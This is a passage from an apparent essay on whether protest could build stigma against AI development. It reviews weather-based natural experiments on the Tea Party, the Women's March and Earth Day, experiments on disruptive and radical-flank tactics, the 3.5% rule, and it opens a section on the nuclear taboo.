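The harm from a small march is also easy to overestimate, because most people never see it and those who do probably weren't expecting a crowd. Thirty people would look like a failure at an event advertised as a "mass march", but not at one advertised as a picket. Organizers can therefore reduce the risk by not promising a crowd they may not get.

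## What protests have done to votes and attitudes

Wouters and Walgrave could choose which crowd each Belgian politician saw on television. Researchers can't assign real protests that way, and these mostly happen where people already support the cause. Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, found that counties that held a march in January 2017 were already more Democratic than the rest and had given a larger share of their votes to female candidates. If those counties later elected more women, the march may not have been the cause.

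Adjusting for past votes, income and race accounts only for differences that researchers have measured. A town that is growing angrier about taxes will hold a bigger rally and later vote differently, even if the rally changes nobody's mind. To separate the rally's effect from that of the anger, researchers need something that changes the size of the rally but is unrelated to the town's politics, and several have used the weather.

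### How rain can stand in for an experiment

A natural experiment is a study that uses a chance event in place of random assignment. Suppose two similar towns plan a rally for the same afternoon, and it rains on one of them. The rain reduces turnout there, and it has nothing to do with what the townspeople think. If the dry town then moves further towards the protesters' views over the next year, its larger rally is a likely cause.

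Some places are wetter than others, and wet regions may vote differently for reasons of their own. Researchers therefore compare places that had the same chance of rain on that date, or measure how far the day's rain departed from what is normal there. They can then estimate the effect of turnout by dividing one difference by another:

*effect per protester = (outcome in dry places − outcome in rainy places) ÷ (turnout in dry places − turnout in rainy places)*

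The best-known study is *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013), which examined the Tea Party, an American movement against taxes and government spending. In counties where it rained on the day of the rallies, the share of the population that attended was 0.082 percentage points lower, and the share that voted Republican the following year was 1.04 points lower. Each extra protester was therefore associated with between 12 and 13 extra Republican votes.

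For this to work, rain has to keep people home from protests, which researchers can check wherever they have crowd counts. Rain also has to be unrelated to local politics. Researchers can test this by checking whether rain on the protest day predicts the results of earlier elections, which it shouldn't. And rain must affect later votes only through protest turnout. Economists call this the exclusion restriction, and no test can fully confirm it.

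The broadest criticism of that last assumption comes from the political scientist Jonathan Mellon, who reviewed 289 studies that used weather in this way and listed 194 things that researchers had linked to weather. Rain could affect the outcome through any of these, rather than through the cause under study. Because the method divides by a small number, even a minor effect of this kind could matter. If rain lowered the Republican vote by 0.1 points for reasons unrelated to the protests, the Tea Party estimate would be too high by about 1.2 votes per protester.

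Rain can also make a protest less effective without reducing turnout. People may go home early without having met anyone, and reporters may not come. Madestam and colleagues concede both points. Both effects still depend on the protest, so they cast more doubt on the estimate of twelve votes per protester than on the conclusion that the protest mattered. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the difference between dry and rainy places without dividing by turnout.

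Another difficulty is that rain falls on whole regions at once, so a study of 2,758 counties has far fewer than 2,758 independent cases. A calculation that ignores this will make the result look more certain than it is. The usual remedy is a placebo test, in which researchers rerun the analysis with rain from hundreds of dates when no protest took place. If rain on many of those dates seems to affect the election as much as rain on the protest day did, the original result could easily be luck. Placebo tests also answer part of Mellon's objection, because if rain affected votes by some route other than the protest, the effect would usually show up on other rainy days too.

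### The Tea Party rallies

On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns were due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended Tea Party rallies across the country. Madestam and colleagues studied 2,758 counties. At least a tenth of an inch of rain fell in 588 of them, which roughly halved turnout there. Rain that day did not predict how counties had voted in 2008, an initial check that supports comparing the rainy counties with the others.

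In the 2010 midterm elections, the Republican share of the vote was 1.55 percentage points higher in counties where it had not rained on the day of the Tea Party rallies. The number of Democratic votes hardly differed, which suggests that the rallies mainly brought out sympathizers who would otherwise have stayed home, and may have won over few people who would have voted Democratic.

Attitudes also still differed 18 months after the protests. In an October 2010 survey of about 1,140 people, strong support for the Tea Party was 5.7 percentage points more common in dry districts, a large gap given that only 12% of the whole sample strongly supported it. People in dry districts were also 4.6 points more likely to feel outraged about the state of the country and 5.8 points more likely to oppose higher taxes on incomes above $250,000.

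The attitude results are fragile, however. When Madestam and colleagues counted only rain that fell within ten miles of the centre of each district, the average effect on beliefs shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The voting result is more robust but still uncertain. They ran placebo tests on 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, and 9.1% of those days produced a larger effect on the Republican vote share in one direction or the other. Researchers usually want that figure to be 5% or less. Chance is a less likely explanation for all the outcomes together, because only 2.9% of the placebo days had a larger average effect across them.

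Members of Congress seem to have responded too. Those from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote in 2010, out of the 24 votes that a conservative group scored, and Democratic members from dry districts were 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire.

Madestam and colleagues argue that Lohmann's signalling model cannot fully explain these results. A politician who knows the weather was good should discount the extra turnout it produced. If she doesn't, or if she hears only about rallies large enough to make the newspaper, the gap between dry and rainy districts should close as she learns about her voters in other ways. The gap was at least as wide in 2010 as in 2009. Two years is a short time to look for a decline, but the result counts against the idea that the rallies worked only by revealing opinions people already held.

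Their preferred explanation is that the rallies brought people together. Dry counties had about 13% more local organizers the following year, and the next round of rallies there was about twice as large. New activists could then persuade their neighbours and get them to vote. This supports PauseAI's hope that protests will recruit members and build a constituency. It gives less support to step 2, which is about people who only see or hear about a crowd.

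### The Women's March and Black Lives Matter

About three million people joined the Women's March on 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration. Larreboure and González planned to use rain to predict turnout, as in the study of the Tea Party rallies, but found no such relationship. They instead used an algorithm to select the best predictor from 50 measures of the weather, which was how far the day's temperature departed from the January average. They found no relationship between turnout in 2017 and the temperature in the six years before, when there was no march.

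An extra 1,000 protesters, about the size of an average county's march, raised the vote share of women and ethnic-minority candidates in the 2018 U.S. House elections by an estimated 13 percentage points, or about 3,000 votes. Women candidates in both parties gained votes, and overall turnout rose. Most of the extra votes went to white women, although the organizers had also wanted to help minority women.

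Letting an algorithm choose stops researchers from picking whichever measure gives the answer they want, but searching through 50 measures makes a coincidental result more likely. An effect of 13 points is also surprisingly large for one afternoon. Part of the explanation could be that people can vote for a woman only if one is on the ballot, so a county's figure depends on who runs as well as on what its voters think.

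Moresi, in *The Impact of the 2017 Women's March on Female Political Representation*, studied candidates and reached a different conclusion. She compared places by their distance from the protests and found that conservative women entered Republican primaries in larger numbers near them, but did not go on to win. Democratic women ran and won in larger numbers whether or not there had been a protest nearby. These results make a large local effect on women of both parties unlikely, but the march may still have helped Democratic women everywhere, through national news or the party's own recruitment.

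The evidence on Black Lives Matter has a more basic problem, because the size of the estimated effect depends on the method. After a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, protests spread across the United States. Klein Teeselink and Melios, in *Weather to protest*, used rainfall to estimate the protests' effect on that November's presidential election. According to King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact*, the Democratic vote share rose by 1.2 to 1.8 points more in counties with protests than in similar counties without them. Klein Teeselink and Melios accounted for neighbouring counties tending to move together, and found that the usual method would have made the effect about three times as large.

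Michael Dickens, an independent researcher who reviewed this literature in 2025, examined the placebo tests in the study that used rainfall to estimate how the George Floyd protests affected the election. Rain in six of nine other fortnights also appeared to have a significant effect on the election. Rain in one of those fortnights, beginning on 29 April, had an apparent effect nearly as large as rain in the protest period, although it could not have reduced protest attendance because Floyd's death was still almost four weeks away.

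Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest that weather tends to persist, so places with a wet spring also had a wet June. If so, the April figure may reflect the effect of rain during the protests. But a hidden difference between wet and dry counties would produce the same pattern, and the placebo tests can't distinguish between these explanations. The rainfall evidence therefore doesn't establish that the protests changed votes. Klein Teeselink and Melios also compared how counties with and without protests changed over time. That comparison avoids the problem with rain but is valid only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

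Other evidence on these protests is mixed. Monthly records from 2,136 counties show no rise in voter registration where protests took place, perhaps because news coverage was so heavy that a local protest made little difference. PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash* describes a shift to the right before the later one towards the Democrats, so a researcher who stopped measuring after a few weeks could have reached the opposite conclusion.

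### School strikes in Germany

In 2019, German pupils in the Fridays for Future movement skipped school to demand faster action on climate change. Marc Fabel and other economists in Germany combined records of nearly 4,000 climate protests with mobile-phone data to estimate how many people from each area took part. They found that the Green Party gained more votes in areas where more people took part, both in 2019 and afterwards.

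Most of the strikers were too young to vote, so their own votes could not have produced this result. The economists found signs that children had influenced their parents. They also found that local newspapers covered the environment more and that Green politicians posted more about climate change. Because participation was not random, the economists had to adjust for it with several statistical methods, so the evidence is less direct than a comparison of wet and dry towns. Influence within families is still relevant because stigma may have to reach AI researchers through their relatives.

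Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl studied the immediate reaction to climate protests in Germany, including school strikes and civil disobedience. Using a long-running survey, they compared the answers of people interviewed shortly before a protest with those of people interviewed shortly after. Concern about climate change was about 1.2 points higher afterwards. The protests probably caused the rise, because interview timing was close to random, but a comparison over days cannot show whether it lasted.

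### Earth Day and values that lasted

Stigma would have to last longer than the news coverage of any one march. The best evidence that a single day of activism can have a lasting effect on values comes from the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. About one in ten Americans took part, between 20 and 25 million people. *Every Day Is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023) matched rainfall on that day with a national survey that asked people between 1977 and 1993 whether the country was spending too little, too much or about the right amount on the environment.

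People who were under 20 on Earth Day were less supportive of environmental spending if they lived somewhere unusually wet that day. About four millimetres of extra rain was associated with a modest rise in opposition, of 0.08 standard deviations. Hungerman and Moorthy compare each extra millimetre to growing a year older, since older people also supported such spending less. Rain on other days that April generally made no difference. In placebo tests using 500 other dates, only 2.4% showed a larger effect on opposition in this age group.

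For the population as a whole, the effect disappeared once Hungerman and Moorthy controlled for the characteristics of each area, and more than a third of the placebo dates produced a larger effect than the real date. The lasting change appeared among people who had been children or teenagers at the time. It was strongest among those of school age and weakened as the researchers added people who had been older than about 15.

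Hungerman and Moorthy also found that wetter places had more carbon monoxide in the air over the next two decades, although 8% of placebo dates produced a larger effect. In the 1980s, a higher share of babies in those places had birth defects, and only 1.2% of placebo dates matched that result. If these differences are real, people changed what they did as well as what they told pollsters. But it is surprising that rain on one Wednesday could affect births more than ten years later, and nobody has traced the steps in between.

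The weakest part of the study is the link between rain and participation. Hungerman and Moorthy had no local crowd counts. In the best survey they could find from the period, only 48 of 1,308 young adults remembered taking part in a protest in 1970. Rain seems to have reduced participation, but the estimate changes with the method. The evidence that Earth Day had an effect therefore relies heavily on 22 April standing out from the days around it.

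Later Earth Days cannot explain why the effect lasted, because few places marked the day again until 1990. National laws such as the Clean Air Act don't explain it either, since they applied equally to towns where it rained and towns where it stayed dry. The age pattern suggests that the people affected were at a stage of life when values form. Many could take part through school, since about 10,000 high schools and 2,000 colleges participated. The result for adults is harder to interpret, because they may have been unmoved, or they may have followed the day on television, in which case local rain would have made no difference.

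Earth Day may also have led to local projects and groups that continued its work for years. For example, in Albion, Michigan, a geology student named Walt Pomeroy led a clean-up of the Kalamazoo River. The town turned that stretch of the river into a park and opened a recycling centre, and Pomeroy founded a confederation that came to represent over 100 student environmental groups. Hungerman and Moorthy point out that Albion might have done all this without Earth Day.

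Among people who were under 20 on Earth Day, the estimated effect of rain was about the same for those who still lived where they had at 16 and those who had moved there since, though the numbers are too small to be sure. If the newcomers adopted their neighbours' values, a local norm had probably formed, which is close to what step 3 requires. But towns that were dry on Earth Day might instead have attracted people who already cared about the environment.

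Earth Day was very different from a march against an industry. A US senator, Gaylord Nelson, proposed it, and many schools organized events or closed so that pupils could pick up litter. Much of the day consisted of lessons, tree planting and cleaning. Children could take part without condemning anyone, and their teachers approved, which may be why it influenced them for so long. Schools might not be as welcoming to a protest that called AI researchers reckless.

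### What the studies show together

Dickens combined the natural experiments into an overall estimate. He had donated to PauseAI US and disclosed that he would prefer to find that protests work. He excluded laboratory experiments and ordinary correlations, as well as Black Lives Matter because of its failed placebo tests. The only nonviolent protests left were the Tea Party, the Women's March and Earth Day.

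Dickens also checked how much the results would change if some relevant studies had gone unpublished. For each real result, he added an imaginary one of equal precision with no effect. The table below gives all effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Protests included | Pooled effect | With imaginary null results added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share for each 1% of the population protesting | Tea Party, Women's March | 11.95 (4.00) | 6.43 (4.01) |
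| Vote share, good weather against bad | Tea Party, Women's March, Earth Day | 1.59 (0.48) | 0.80 (0.41) |
| Favourability towards the protesters' aims | Tea Party, Earth Day | 2.68 (2.32) | 0.74 (0.65) |

The estimated effect on vote share, 1.59 points, is more than three times its standard error and remains just significant when the imaginary null results are added. For Earth Day, one of the estimate's three parts, Dickens used attitudes to environmental spending instead of votes, because no election followed it in the way the midterms followed the Tea Party. The estimate per protester includes only real elections and is also significant, but not when the imaginary results are added.

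The evidence is much weaker for favourability, the outcome closest to stigma. The pooled estimate is 2.68 points with a standard error of 2.32, which is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. That doesn't mean protests have no effect on attitudes. The pool contains only two results, which differ widely. One is a gain of 5.7 points in strong support for the Tea Party, and the other is a gain of 0.9 points in support for environmental spending. The environmental figure comes from the Earth Day analysis and covers all ages, and the gain disappeared when extra controls were added. The gain among people under 20 was 1.67 points and held up better.

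In 2022 James Özden and Sam Glover of Social Change Lab, a protest research group, reviewed a wider range of evidence and were more confident. They found strong evidence that protest movements can have significant short-term effects and can achieve their aims in North America and Western Europe. They had medium confidence that movements can shift votes by 2 to 5% and public opinion by up to 10%. They had low confidence in effects on policy and in long-term effects on opinion, and building stigma would require lasting changes in opinion.

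Dickens thinks most of these ratings are fair but says that Özden and Glover trusted some individual studies too much. For example, they accepted the Black Lives Matter result as causal and treated Wasow's comparison of similar counties during the civil rights movement almost as an experiment. They could also draw on a meta-analysis of laboratory studies by Orazani and colleagues, which found that people who read about nonviolent protests express more support for the cause. But people who express support to a researcher may never act on it.

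Dickens accepts the medium-confidence rating for public opinion partly on the grounds that people who vote differently have probably changed their minds. The Tea Party results give a reason to doubt this, because the rallies won votes for Republicans without taking a noticeable number from Democrats, and people can start voting without changing their opinions. A movement's effect on votes is therefore a poor guide to how many people it has persuaded, and an even worse guide to how many now find its opponents shameful.

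### From votes to shunning

None of these studies measured whether people avoided or looked down on anyone. Hungerman and Moorthy found that adults who had been children in dry towns wanted more spending on the environment, but nobody asked them whether they would work for a company that polluted rivers or be embarrassed by a brother who did. A vote is an even weaker sign of stigma, because it is secret and loses the voter no friends. An engineer could vote for a party that promises to restrain AI companies and still apply for a job at one.

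The same methods could measure stigma if researchers chose different outcomes. After a large march against AI, they could compare cities where it rained that day with cities where it stayed dry, looking at how many university students apply for jobs at AI companies or how parents would feel about a child joining one. Research on climate marches and the oil industry comes closer to measuring stigma than the election studies do.

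Comparing wet and dry places can also miss a real effect because it detects only local differences. A protest that changed opinion equally across the country would appear to have done nothing. This matters for AI because most people would hear of a protest through national news, and a comparison between towns could miss stigma that spread that way.

The choice of which protests to study has the opposite effect, and probably makes protest look more powerful than it usually is. This kind of study needs simultaneous events in hundreds of places, so researchers use famous national protests, and protests tend to become famous when public feeling is already moving their way. Supporters of the American protests also had obvious candidates to vote for, such as Republicans or the women on the ballot. The Tea Party rallies drew about 0.16% of the American population. The same share of Britain's population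 would be about 110,000 people, whereas the march against AI in London in early 2026 drew 300.

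## Peaceful, disruptive and violent protest compared

Peaceful protest includes both a march along a police-approved route and a sit-in that blocks a motorway. Observers may sympathize with the march and resent the sit-in, and the argument for stigma depends on them siding with the protesters. It therefore helps to separate orderly protest, which stays within the law and obstructs few people, from disruptive protest, which deliberately obstructs people or breaks rules without hurting anyone. Violent protest injures people or destroys property. Researchers draw these lines in different places, which explains some of their disagreements.

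### Black-led protest in the 1960s

The fullest comparison within one country is Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), which covers Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Wasow argues that a minority with little power can still influence politics by giving the news media something to report, and that its tactics affect how reporters describe its demands. Civil rights leaders often protested in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. They also chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers on camera.

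When police or white vigilantes attacked nonviolent protesters, coverage increased and reporters still wrote mainly about rights. When protesters used violence, reporters wrote about riots and disorder, even where the police had held back. Wasow tested this on 3,213 newspaper articles about a random sample of 500 protests. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles about nonviolent protests as in articles about violent ones, where "shot" was about three times as common. In articles about nonviolent protests, "store" often referred to a boycott or a lunch-counter sit-in, while 77% of the articles about violent protests that used the word also mentioned a riot.

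Public concern changed in a similar way. During a wave of nonviolent protest, the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. By August 1967, after several summers of riots, about 41% named crime and disorder.

Wasow measured the effect on votes by following the same counties through the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. The Democrats were by then the party of civil rights. In counties that were at least 90% white, the Democratic share rose by about 1.6 percentage points if there had been a nonviolent protest within 100 miles in the previous two years. A violent protest nearby reduced it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. This method removes fixed differences between counties, but the estimates could still be biased if opinion in some counties was already changing.

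Only the result for violent protest also has support from a natural experiment. After Martin Luther King's assassination on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, about 95% of them within a week. Wasow used that week's rainfall to estimate that a violent protest nearby cut the Democratic vote share in mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain earlier or later in April had no significant relationship with the vote, which is reassuring, though Wasow checked only these two periods, while Madestam and colleagues checked hundreds of dates for the Tea Party. Comparisons that didn't use rain put the loss at only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Wasow could not do the same for nonviolent protest because the records include only 18 Black-led nonviolent protests in the four weeks after King's death.

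Even a small loss of votes could have mattered in the close 1968 election. Wasow simulated that election 10,000 times without the April violence, assuming that the violence had lowered the Democratic vote share by about two percentage points in the affected counties. Hubert Humphrey, who lost the actual election to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the simulations.

The political scientist Ryan Enos warns in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying these results directly to the present, because the riots of the 1960s took place near a peak of racial tension and destroyed far more than recent ones. Violence may also have won some concessions. Wasow cites research by Enos and others that found violent protest in Los Angeles moved some voters towards more liberal positions on education measures.

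The results for nonviolent protest are encouraging for a campaign against AI but hard to reproduce. The civil rights movement's opponents discredited themselves by beating people on camera. An AI company can avoid this by locking its doors, issuing a polite statement and waiting for the protesters to leave.

### Why disruption loses sympathy

Experiments can vary tactics while holding everything else constant. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani et al., 2021) combined studies of how people who belong to neither side respond to a movement's tactics. Nonviolent movements gained support by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. For violent movements, the change in support was −0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12), which is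 statistically indistinguishable from zero.

So nonviolence had an advantage mostly because it gained support, and little of that advantage came from violence losing support. This seems to conflict with Wasow's finding that violence lost votes, but people in an experiment typically read about a movement once, and the movement may be invented. Voters in 1968 had seen years of riots and heard politicians campaign on law and order.

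Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, a survey experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries, found that nonviolent tactics strongly increased support compared with violent ones. People seemed to prefer nonviolence mainly because they thought it was right, and much less because they expected it to work.

Orazani and colleagues count blocking a road or peacefully occupying a government building as nonviolent, since neither is meant to cause physical harm. Their result is a good reason to avoid violence, but it can't show whether an orderly march wins more support than a blockade.

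*The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, makes that comparison. It defines extreme protest as protest that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, so it includes blocking motorways as well as vandalism. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five they also supported its central cause less. Observers thought the tactics immoral, felt less emotional connection to the protesters, and stopped seeing them as people like themselves. The dilemma is that the same tactics attract publicity and put pressure on institutions.

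An experiment in an earlier draft of the paper used a fictional animal rights group called Free the Vulnerable. Average support was 3.07 among people who read that the group had marched peacefully and 2.60 among those who read that it had used unlawful tactics, such as breaking into an animal-testing laboratory. Support was about the same, at 2.62, among those who read about even more extreme tactics.

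Protesters who used extreme tactics lost support even among people who shared their politics. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump protesters who held up cars on their way to a rally. Activists seem not to expect this. Of the 121 activists the researchers surveyed, 114 were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they generally believed such tactics would increase public support.

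Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, has argued that a disruptive protest has succeeded when people say they back the cause but can't stand the methods, because only their view of the cause matters. But those people may have backed the cause before the protest, perhaps more strongly. The five experiments in which support for the cause fell are evidence against his view.

James Özden makes a better objection in a critique titled *Feinberg et al., 2020*. Experimenters show the orderly protest and the disruptive one to equal numbers of people, but outside the experiment the disruptive protest gets far more coverage. Suppose a march persuades two in every 100 people who hear of it, and a blockade persuades one. If ten times as many people hear of the blockade, it wins five times as many supporters. But if the blockade instead puts off one in every 100, the extra coverage makes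 the loss ten times larger.

The objection therefore depends on whether disruption is better or worse than no protest at all, which an experiment comparing it only with an orderly march can't settle. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with a control condition. Compared with that condition, reading about extreme tactics reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax. More extreme tactics caused larger reductions.

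Other researchers found damage only to the activists' own reputation. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian students and the other of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a rally with placards or activists who blockaded a property and spray-painted it. The blockade made people think worse of the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement or for climate action. With samples of that size, they could easily have missed a small loss of support, so their results may differ less from the earlier findings than they appear to.

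### The radical flank effect

A group that loses sympathy could still help its allies. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for when the actions of a movement's more extreme members change support for its moderates. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), Haines found a positive effect in donations to the seven major American civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970. The usual explanation is that a group that lobbies politicians looks more reasonable beside one that blocks roads. The effect could also be negative if the public blames the whole movement for what its extremists do.

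History alone can't easily show which effect is stronger. Radicals may turn to extreme tactics because moderates are already gaining support, and the extremism would then look like the cause of the moderates' success.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the first group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and threw animals' blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks. In the climate experiment, it either marched or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars.

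The moderate group gained support in both experiments when the other group used radical tactics. Its average score rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first, on animal rights, and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second, which used a different scale. Each gain is about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group fell by 0.95 points, about four times the moderate group's gain. Support for the movement's broader aims did not measurably change.

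Radical tactics produced this effect, but radical demands did not. When the radical group demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year, instead of a phase-out of some uses over 15 years, support for the moderate group did not increase. If the same is true of AI, demanding a permanent ban will not by itself make a pause look moderate.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may have favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and the contrast was fresh. The researchers also described the groups as separate organizations, whereas opponents in a real dispute have a strong incentive to tell the public that the two are the same.

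*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a real protest. It reports a survey of 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support and identify more with Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate group. But awareness was not randomly assigned. The United Nations held its annual climate conference that month, and people who followed climate news more closely because of it might have both heard more about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth.

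The experiment with the control condition found no radical flank effect, so the effect is probably real in some circumstances but small and unreliable. The effect also has limited relevance to stigma, because Ostarek and colleagues measured feelings about Friends of the Earth, and a person can come to like an environmental charity more without thinking any worse of someone who works for Shell.

### Helpful and harmful disruption

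The studies suggest several conditions under which disruption is more likely to help, although no experiment has tested them all together. One condition is that the disruption hurts nobody. Reimer (2025) cites a study by Shuman and colleagues in which protest that broke social norms without violence won more concessions from the people most resistant to change than either orderly or violent protest did. This fits with the activist's dilemma, because people can give in to protesters they dislike. Insulate Britain, a very unpopular group, blocked roads to demand better-insulated homes. According to Vote Earth Now, the government drew up plans in 2022 to insulate thousands of homes, though the roadblocks may not have been the reason.

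Concessions of this kind could slow AI development without creating any stigma. A council might refuse permission for a data centre to avoid months of blockades, even if it considers the owners respectable. Stigma requires observers to adopt the protesters' moral judgement, and Feinberg and colleagues found that people distance themselves from protesters whose conduct they consider immoral. Observers could then stigmatise the activists instead of the developers.

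The target probably matters too. When Black students sat at a lunch counter that refused to serve them, anyone watching could see what they objected to, whereas throwing soup at a van Gogh has to be explained before people connect it with oil. Laura Thomas-Walters, a researcher and Extinction Rebellion activist who co-wrote a review of 50 studies of climate activism, argues that disruption should be aimed at institutions such as banks, corporations and universities. By that reasoning, a sit-in at an AI company's office should do less harm to the cause than blocking commuters who have nothing to do with AI.

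Protesters can reduce the damage by explaining why their cause is urgent. Feinberg and colleagues suggest doing this with signs, so that drivers stuck in traffic can see a reason for the protest other than malice. News coverage also matters. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* reports that many outlets, especially on the right, described radical climate protests in negative and polarizing language. It also advises activists to check regularly whether a tactic still has public support.

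A radical flank can help only if the movement also has moderates who are distinct from the radicals and recognizable to the public. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for half a century when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25. Few people could name a moderate group that campaigns on AI, so a blockade might be the first thing the public learned about the movement.

### The 3.5% rule

Campaigners often cite a much larger comparison as proof that peaceful protest works. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes how the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled records of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Chenoweth had doubted that nonviolence worked better, so they set strict rules. A campaign needed at least 1,000 participants and had to seek the overthrow of a regime, not its reform. It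 counted as a success only if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak and without material help from abroad.

More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference to broad participation, varied tactics, discipline under repression, and defections among the people a regime depends on. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on a crowd demanding that Slobodan Milošević step down. Some later explained that they thought they had seen a friend or cousin among the protesters.

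The 3.5% rule, drawn from the same data, is that no government has survived once 3.5% of the population has mobilized against it at a single peak event. In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people. The million marchers in PauseAI UK's scenario would be about 1.4% of the population.

Neither finding carries over directly to AI, because the campaigns aimed to bring down governments or win territorial independence. PBS (2023) notes that the data left out causes such as women's suffrage and animal cruelty, where success is harder to define. The American civil rights movement is missing for a similar reason. Matthews (2020) argues that Extinction Rebellion misused the rule by applying it to policy change in a liberal democracy, and that this drew the group away from strategies that might have worked better.

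A pause on AI also differs as a goal from removing a dictator. Milošević's fall was a single event in one country, whereas a pause would have to bind several companies and governments for years, including in countries where nobody had marched.

In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), Chenoweth says the 3.5% figure describes past movements and doesn't guarantee success. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. The figure isn't a requirement either, since most successful nonviolent movements never reached it. In a passage that the Commons Library quotes, Chenoweth also describes mass participation as usually "the tip of the iceberg", because many more people sympathize than march. A movement that gathered 3.5% of the population without that wider support might achieve little.

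The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has also fallen, from 65% in the 1990s to below 34% since 2010, according to Harvard Magazine. Chenoweth's explanations include better-prepared regimes, fewer defections by security forces, and movements that rely on street protest alone.

Research on defections may be more useful to critics of AI than the 3.5% figure. Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking found that movements can win with very few participants if they target the right supporters of a regime and set off a cascade of defections. In step 4 of the argument, AI researchers and investors would similarly withdraw. But this may be harder to bring about, because an engineer may not know anyone in a march against AI, whereas the Belgrade police recognized people they knew among the protesters.

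### Whether orderly protest is too easy to ignore

PauseAI keeps its protests legal and avoids disruption, which protects it from the activist's dilemma but may bring it less attention. Wasow found that protester violence brought more and longer articles, placed nearer the front page, even after accounting for police violence. A reporter covering a nonviolent picket in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, found it a dull story, although such a picket had never happened there before. Chenoweth thinks demonstrations convey less urgency than they used to, because the internet has made it easier to bring thousands of people onto the streets.

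Yet the best evidence that protest works comes from mostly orderly events. The Tea Party rallies, the Women's March and the first Earth Day did not depend on blockades. The 1963 March on Washington was nonviolent, and the *New York Times* treated it as historic. The review by Thomas-Walters and colleagues at the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication found strong evidence that climate activism influences public opinion, and that protest usually increases support when it is peaceful but not when it is violent.

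These orderly protests were also enormous. Reporters could hardly ignore three million people at the Women's March, but they can easily ignore 300 in London. In Wouters and Walgrave's study, Belgian politicians responded to orderly crowds, but the researchers had shown them a television report of the protest, which a real protest might not get. So the main weakness of orderly protest is probably that too few people notice it, which matters most while a movement is still small.

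Willer and his co-authors suggest that a new movement could use extreme tactics to get noticed, then return to moderate ones to win support. They haven't tested whether the public would forget the earlier tactics, and a bad reputation would probably make it harder for a movement to discredit others. Hunger strikes, which some opponents of AI have held outside companies' offices, might avoid part of the problem. They show commitment and can attract reporters without obstructing anyone, so experiments on blockades and vandalism are a poor guide to how the public would react to them.

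## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although American leaders in the 1950s expected the weapons to become ordinary. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought the smaller ones would inevitably come to be treated as conventional weapons. Nuclear power, which grew out of the same research, began with wide public support, lost it in the 1970s and has recently won much of it back. Both technologies drew mass protests for decades, with crowds far larger than any that has marched against AI.

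### How using the bomb became unthinkable

In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) defines the nuclear taboo as the belief that nobody may use nuclear weapons first. She distinguishes this belief from the behaviour of not using them, because a government could refrain for years out of caution alone.

Few people held this belief in 1945. About 86% of Americans surveyed soon after the war approved of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. American bombers had already burned Tokyo that March, killing 80,000 to 100,000 people, and most US leaders saw the atomic bomb as a continuation of that kind of warfare. Some of the scientists who built it hoped that armies would abandon it as they had abandoned poison gas, which they used in the First World War but not on the battlefields of the Second.

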